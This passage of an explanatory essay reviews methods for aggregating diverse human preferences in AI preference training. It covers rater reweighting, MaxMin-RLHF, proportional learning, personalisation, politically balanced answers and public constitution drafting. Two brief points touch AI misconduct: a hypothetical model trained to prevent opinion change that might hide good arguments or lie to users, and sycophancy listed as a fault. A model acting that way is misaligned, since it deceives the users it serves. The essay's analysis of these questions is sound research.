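The reply is strongest when the company publishes the text it actually uses. A general constitution can be public while the rater guidelines and the judge's criteria, which affect the reward more directly, stay private. Even a complete text doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the raters, the pooling and the starting model also affect it. The values that Christian and colleagues found in reward models came partly from the underlying language models, and no specification had called for them.

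Explaining a model's particular decision is even harder. A lawyer can cross-examine an official about why she refused a benefit. A model can also produce an explanation, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that no one can reliably confirm that the reasoning it displays produced its answer. Courts also publish their reasons and hear appeals, so in those respects they are easier to correct than most chatbots.

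An owner who can remove a bias in a week can add one just as quickly, without the delays that slow a new government's attempts to change a court. Preference training therefore doesn't seem to make a target technically hard to change, at least where a developer can retrain the model or restore an earlier version. The greater danger is that a few people can change the target quickly and nobody else can make them reverse the change.

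### Questions for an auditor

| Question | What to ask for | A reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the target? | The specification, rater guidelines and judge criteria, with the names or roles of those who approved them, and any requests from owners, customers or governments | The company can produce its public constitution but not the guidelines its raters used |
| Who may contest it? | A way for users, raters and affected groups to object, a deadline for replying, and past objections with their outcomes | Large customers get an answer and nobody else does |
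| What does the company log? | Dated versions of the documents, comparisons, reward model and system prompt, with test results before and after each change | Two changes took effect together, and no test separates them |
| Who can reverse a change? | A person with the authority to do it, a saved earlier version, and the date of the last reversal | Only the person who ordered the change can undo it |

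An agency that uses a model to make decisions about people needs further records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend logging the inputs, the model and prompt versions, the sources the model retrieved and its uncertainty, in a form that lets officials compare cases. Officials should also be able to change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes, which is more informative than the model's explanation. An agency that can switch providers without rebuilding its systems has some leverage when a developer refuses to correct a problem.

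A company's written answers to these questions can describe a process it doesn't follow. The auditor should therefore choose one past change to the model's behaviour on a contested topic and trace it from the request, through the new wording and the training run, to the test results. The auditor should then ask the company to restore the previous behaviour in a test copy, and record who had to agree and how long it took.

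## Choosing a remedy and knowing its cost

A remedy for one fault can leave another untouched or make it worse. A more representative panel won't help much if strong optimisation is turning a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Giving each user a personal model may end the neglect of minorities, but its answers may only repeat what that user already thinks. A developer therefore needs to know which step produced a fault before trying to fix it.

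### Correcting the sample, and what stays behind

Reweighting costs little if the developer has recorded each rater's group. In the example where two thirds of the raters came from group X, reweighting restored the population's even split between answers A and B and removed the reward gap. A quota of 150 raters from each group would have done the same without losing precision, but recruiting them costs more when people from group Y are hard to find.

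Neither correction touches the reference model. Suppose it already gives A 70% of the time. With the skewed panel and $\beta = 5$, training raises that to 95%. With the corrected panel it stays at 70%, still 20 points from the population. To close the rest of the gap, the developer can rebalance the example answers used for imitation, or set the reward advantage of A to

$$\Delta r = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)$$

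where $p$ is the share of answers the developer wants to be A and $q_0$ is the reference model's share. Here $\Delta r$ is −0.17, a small handicap for A. This follows from the idealised formula for the trained model. It requires measuring $q_0$ question by question, so it suits a short list of contested questions better than everything users might ask.

Lowering $\beta$ is a simpler remedy for amplification, but it affects every preference. In the begging example, going from $\beta = 5$ to $\beta = 1$ brings the shelter answer back to the raters' 60%. But an answer that 90% of raters prefer, perhaps because the alternative contains an error, also falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

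### Three ideas of a fair result

Members of a representative panel still disagree, so the developer needs a rule for handling disagreement. In an invented town, 70% of people like the cash answer best and 30% prefer that the model advise giving nothing. Both groups find the shelter answer acceptable. The table shows each group's satisfaction with each answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average |
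|---|---|---|---|
| Give cash | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Give to a shelter | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

A developer might aim for the best average result, the best result for the worst-off group, or answers in proportion to people's first choices, and each aim produces a different model.

| Aim | What the model advises | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always cash | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
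| Best for the worst-off | Always the shelter | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Proportional | Cash 70% of the time, nothing 30% | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |

The proportional model never mentions the shelter, because nobody ranks the shelter first, and the model has the lowest average. A rule that protects the worst-off looks attractive in this example, but it ignores the size of each group. If the minority shrank to 1% of the town, always advising cash would give an average of 9.9, but the rule would still select the shelter, lowering the average to 6.

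### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues followed their impossibility result with a method for protecting minorities, MaxMin-RLHF. It works in two stages:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. During reinforcement learning, calculate each group's average reward, take a training step that raises the lowest one, and then check again which group is lowest.

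The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_u(x,y)\,]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. The sorting stage needs no demographic labels, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

In the larger of their two experiments, the researchers tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model, while GPT-4 played users who each had one of two conflicting preferences. The sorting stage put every user in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers with the original model's. These are the win rates for the first of three pairs of groups.

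| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups equal in size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The paper's claimed gain for minorities of "over 33%" matches the relative rise from 45.1 to 60.0, which is 15 percentage points. But the researchers seem to have fitted MaxMin's reward models to an even mix of users, so the first row is a fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gained 8 points in this pair and only 2 or 3 in the others. The larger group lost at most about one point compared with the single-reward model that suited it best. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the test used 50 prompts and GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the verdicts.

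A more basic problem is deciding which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits the comparisons equally well. But it can make that group appear better off and shift training toward another group. The developer has to choose a common zero and scale for the groups' rewards because the comparisons can't determine either.

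*APPA* (2026) objects that serving the least satisfied group first reduces overall alignment. It proposes a softer rule that gives more weight to groups whose past rewards have been low, but never reduces any other group's weight to zero.

### A separate reward for each group

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, keep the groups' rewards separate without deciding how to weigh them. They simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, converted the raters' 971 comparisons into numerical representations, sorted these into three clusters, and trained a small reward model on each. Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with three. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

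The single reward model did worse than a coin toss, so it was easy to beat. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment can't show how a group's small size affects it. The clusters only partly matched the real groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers didn't train a language model, and anyone who does will have to decide how to use three rewards. Combining them brings back the aggregation problem. Using a different one for each kind of user is a form of personalisation.

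### Giving answers in proportion

A model could instead give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, show how to approximate this from pooled comparisons, without knowing who made them. For each answer, they find its worst result against any other answer and call that share $u_i$. Anyone who ranks an answer first would choose it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't be higher than $u_i$. The model then gives each answer in proportion:

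$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

In the earlier begging example, 55% ranked cash first and 45% ranked the shelter first. The worst results are also 55% for cash and 45% for the shelter, with zero for giving nothing. These add up to 100%, so the model reproduces the first choices exactly. Ordinary training at $\beta = 5$ gave the shelter answer 93% of the time.

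The recovery isn't always exact. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, so the method gives each answer a third of the time, although nobody ranks B first. A population divided equally among all six possible rankings would produce the same ties, and for that population a third each would be right. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish such populations using comparisons alone.

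The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF, without a penalty for leaving the reference model, beat a random recommendation 78% of the time but ignored some people's favourites. The proportional method beat a random recommendation 60% of the time, and it recommended every film at least 49% as often as the film's share of first choices. An adjustable parameter in the method trades off giving every group a proportional share against always choosing the answer that beats all others by a majority. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee both.

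The results on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters were much less clear. The proportional method did slightly better than DPO on proportionality when the simulated groups differed in expertise (0.54 against 0.52), about the same when they differed in how much information they wanted, and worse when they differed on style (0.75 against 0.80). It also needed more computation.

A model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity doesn't match answers to the users who prefer them. If 55% of users prefer cash and the model advises it 55% of the time whoever asks, the chance that a random user gets their favourite answer is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2$, or 50.5%. Always advising cash would raise that to 55%. The argument for proportionality is that it represents both views, which matters only where people can reasonably differ.

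### When raters have a reason to lie

Proportional rules also reduce the gain from lying. In the film experiment, Kim and colleagues let one group misreport its rankings to promote its favourite. On average, this raised the favourite's probability by 5.5 percentage points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under the proportional method at a moderate setting.

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to misreport preferences. For each question, the developer picks a person at random and answers as that person would. A person's report matters only if they are picked, so no one gains by lying. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a single model can reproduce this lottery's average effect on every person, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.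 The proof assumes that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the answers.

They also show that ordinary pooled training can have the same average effect as picking a random rater each time. This happens when the questions in use match the questions in training and developers use the fitted preferences as they are, as in the two-answer begging example at $\beta = 1$. With stronger optimisation, the average effects differ.

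The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant only one time in five, however much the students who need it would gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case such a rule delivers a vanishingly small fraction of the achievable welfare. That case didn't arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They consider misreporting a minor problem for today's chatbots, so most developers would be accepting this drawback for protection against misreporting that they don't yet need.

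Another of their proposals is more useful now. The developer maximises average welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a set floor. This gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. The highest-average rule, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, because protecting a small number of people made everyone else worse off. These results are calculated from fitted preferences on 15 features, and the researchers didn't tune a language model to test them.

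### A model for each person

When people want different things, the obvious remedy is to personalise the model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. A person in the minority on formality, length and detail gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks.

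Without any training, developers can give the model a user's stated preferences and past chats along with the question. They can also train a small add-on for each user and leave the main model unchanged. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these add-ons from one graphics processor, so cost is a weaker objection than it used to be.

Her case is convincing for style, because giving one person short answers doesn't affect someone who prefers long ones. It is less convincing for opinions, where separate rewards can widen the gap between groups. In the two-group example, 80% of X and 20% of Y prefer answer A. With a balanced panel and a neutral reference model, everyone gets A half the time. If each group gets its own reward and training runs at $\beta = 5$, people in X see A 99.9% of the time and people in Y see it 0.1% of the time. The 60-point gap between the groups' preferences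 becomes a gap of almost 100 points between their chatbots' answers.

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap people among views they already hold, but argues that pooled training has the opposite fault. She cites an experiment in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, format and level of expertise can adapt to the user, but factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, she would allow personalisation only if users can see and correct what the system has inferred about them and still encounter other views.

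The boundary is sensible, but the topics in the middle make pooling controversial, and Gârbacea's safeguards for those are still only a plan. She suggests maximising each user's satisfaction subject to a minimum of diversity, which leaves somebody to decide what counts as diverse. Learning values from individuals is also difficult in practice because their ratings can be inconsistent. The person who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 would provide very little information for a personal model, while pooling at least averages out that sort of noise. Gârbacea answers that unstable preferences call for better modelling, and she is probably right for habits such as length of answer.

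### Answers that opposed camps accept

On political questions, some researchers look for answers that both sides approve of. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls this aim "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should find that an answer fairly includes their view, and the share who do should be the same on both sides.

He rejects the simpler idea of training a model to have no effect on people's opinions. A developer could do this by penalising the model whenever a user's voting intention changes, but the training would then penalise every change equally, including those that better information ought to cause. The resulting model would work to stop users from changing their minds, and might hide a good argument or lie to do so.

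To find an answer with maximum equal approval, researchers ask people where they stand on the issue, have them rate candidate answers, and discard any answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. Among those left, they choose the one with the smallest difference between the sides. In symbols,

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \; |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of answers that survive. Discarding answers first matters, as some invented figures show.

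| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 80% | 35% |
| Says only that people disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each side's best case | 68% | 66% |

Both camps approve of the evasive answer equally, but both prefer the one that makes each side's case. When equal approval is possible, this procedure picks the same answer as maximising the approval of the less satisfied side. It is therefore a version of the worst-off rule, with political camps as the groups. Unlike separately trained rewards, approval rates also have a natural zero and a common scale.

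*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues. Five current models gave their ordinary answers to 200 questions from Reddit, which ranged from neutral to highly charged. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one with a short paragraph for each, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants rated four answers on different issues, without knowing which model had written them.

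The two-sided answers most often came closest to maximum equal approval, with an average difference between camps of under 5%. Participants approved more of answers that took their own side, but the average gap was under 10%. This small gap suggests that a company could give balanced answers without losing many partisan users. Ordinary answers from every model except Grok pleased the liberal side more, and answers to charged questions earned lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

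The averages are more reliable than the result for any single answer, because each answer had only about 19 ratings, divided between the two camps. Participants also rated one answer per issue and then moved on, so the study doesn't show whether they would return to a balanced chatbot. The researchers didn't train a model either. If a company trained one on approval ratings, organised partisans could give low ratings to everything but their own side's arguments and shift the supposedly neutral point toward their own views. Stray and colleagues limit the definition to disputes over values, and on a factual question, training for equal approval could reward an answer for being vague about the truth.

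Giving a model a standing instruction to be neutral takes much less work than the remedies above. Researchers at the Hoover Institution collected 180,126 judgments of pairs of answers to 30 political prompts and found that such an instruction reduced the slant people perceived. But the instruction doesn't correct the reward, and whoever next changes the model's instructions can remove it.

### Drafting common ground

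In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a divided group can support. They asked people in Britain for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted statements, and people rated how much they agreed with them. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict each person's rating from their written opinion, and ranked new drafts by their predicted appeal to the whole group. People preferred the resulting statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what people had written.

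Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a round of criticism in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, known as the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion.
2. The model drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule.
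3. Members criticise the winning statement.
4. The model revises it, and members vote on the result.

In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included dissenters' criticisms. The results were similar in a virtual assembly with a representative British sample.

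This is better evidence than most of the aggregation research has, because real people wrote, criticised and voted. But each statement comes from a particular group, and a chatbot answers millions of people who haven't deliberated with anybody. Developers could use such statements as example answers or as principles for an AI judge, but neither experiment tried that. A group can also agree on something that is mistaken.

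### Asking the public to write the rules

Two companies have asked members of the public about the written rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*. The organisers kept principles that had support across the voters' opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the results as training instructions. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

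Anthropic then trained one small model on each document. According to the 2024 paper on the project, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did as well as the other model in language and mathematics. The two models had about the same political leanings, so public drafting alone may not remove a political lean.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to judge model answers on contentious subjects and compared their views with its specification, the Model Spec. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document. It changed some passages where they didn't and declined or postponed other changes.

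In both projects, the company chose the method, interpreted the results and made the final decision. Such consultation can improve a text, but nobody outside the company can insist on a change. Keeping only principles with broad support also removes the most divisive ones. If a town splits evenly over giving to beggars, neither side's rule will be kept, and the model's answer will still depend on the raters, the AI judge or the base model.

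### Whether voting theory should be the guide

Conitzer and colleagues want the field to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions. They argue that feedback from a wider range of people, combined in a principled way, would be fairer and often more accurate, and would make people more willing to accept the system. Developers would also avoid repeating mistakes that voting theorists found decades ago.

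Besides counting votes, social choice theory covers how to select a citizens' assembly that resembles the population, how people can delegate their say to someone they trust, and how to choose several winners instead of one. A chatbot could use this last kind of rule to answer a divisive question with a list of the three views that together best represent the public. That may be better than any single answer, and it resembles the two-sided answers that did well in the study by Stray and colleagues.

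Conitzer and colleagues imagine 23 voters in an example that is probably the best argument both for taking the theory seriously and against expecting too much of it.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which sets aside the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle, elects B. A developer who never chose a rule has therefore made a consequential decision by accident. The developer can use the theory to learn what each rule guarantees, but not to determine which guarantee to choose or which winner is right.

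Critics can also object that language models don't fit the theory well. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a prompt has an unlimited number of possible answers, and the result has to extend to prompts nobody voted on. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to describe a model by its effects on people's welfare, but it depends on their assumption that preferences have a simple form.

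A more radical objection is that preferences are the wrong input. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences and propose that everyone with a stake negotiate standards instead. This objection has some force where raters have no settled view or can't tell a true answer from a false one, because no voting rule can fix the preferences they report. But people who negotiate standards still need a voting rule to settle their remaining disagreements.

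The theory is therefore most useful for testing a choice of rule. Before training, a developer can apply several rules to the same comparisons. The choice hardly matters where all the results agree, but where they differ, someone accountable should choose a rule and write down why.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Sign | Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative raters | Results change after weighting by group | Quotas or reweighting | Recruitment, personal data, some precision | Sound statistics, but modest effects in trained models |
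| Amplified majority | The model gives an answer more often than raters chose it | Lower $\beta$, or an adjusted reward | Weaker training on everything else, or measurement of each question | Follows from theory, with little testing |
| Neglected group | The reward model predicts that group's choices badly | Training for the worst-off, or a welfare floor | Lower average satisfaction | Small simulations and fitted preferences |
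| Erased disagreement | Answers vary less than people's views | Proportional training | Many users get an answer they dislike | Clear for films, roughly level with DPO for a language model |
| Strategic raters | Organised shifts in ratings | Random dictatorship | Strong needs count no more than mild wishes | Proofs under strong assumptions |
| Unsuitable style | Users keep asking for the same changes | Personalised style | Privacy, and echoing if it spreads to opinions | Gains on a benchmark |
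| Sycophancy | Answers follow the user's stated view | A penalty for agreement | Needs a reliable way to detect agreement | A proof and related experiments |
| Political one-sidedness | One camp approves much less than the other | Two-sided answers | Slightly lower approval from partisans | A large study of answers, without training |
| Unaccountable rules | Nobody outside the company can change them | Public drafting with a binding vote | Time, and loss of control for the company | Consultations only, none of them binding |

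Personalisation is the remedy most visibly in use. OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in 2023 and memory controls in 2024, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* cites the announcements. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved its election answers slightly toward users' own parties. Public input has reached products on a small scale. OpenAI used it to change its Model Spec, and Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from its 2023 project to the constitution for Claude 3.

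Companies also test for political slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an automated evaluation for tracking objectivity over time. Stray and colleagues, however, criticise companies' tests for vague definitions and for not asking people on each side what they think. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes eight ways to approximate neutrality and leaves the question of which ones developers use to future research. The research on worst-off, proportional and strategy-resistant rules doesn't report their use in any commercial chatbot.
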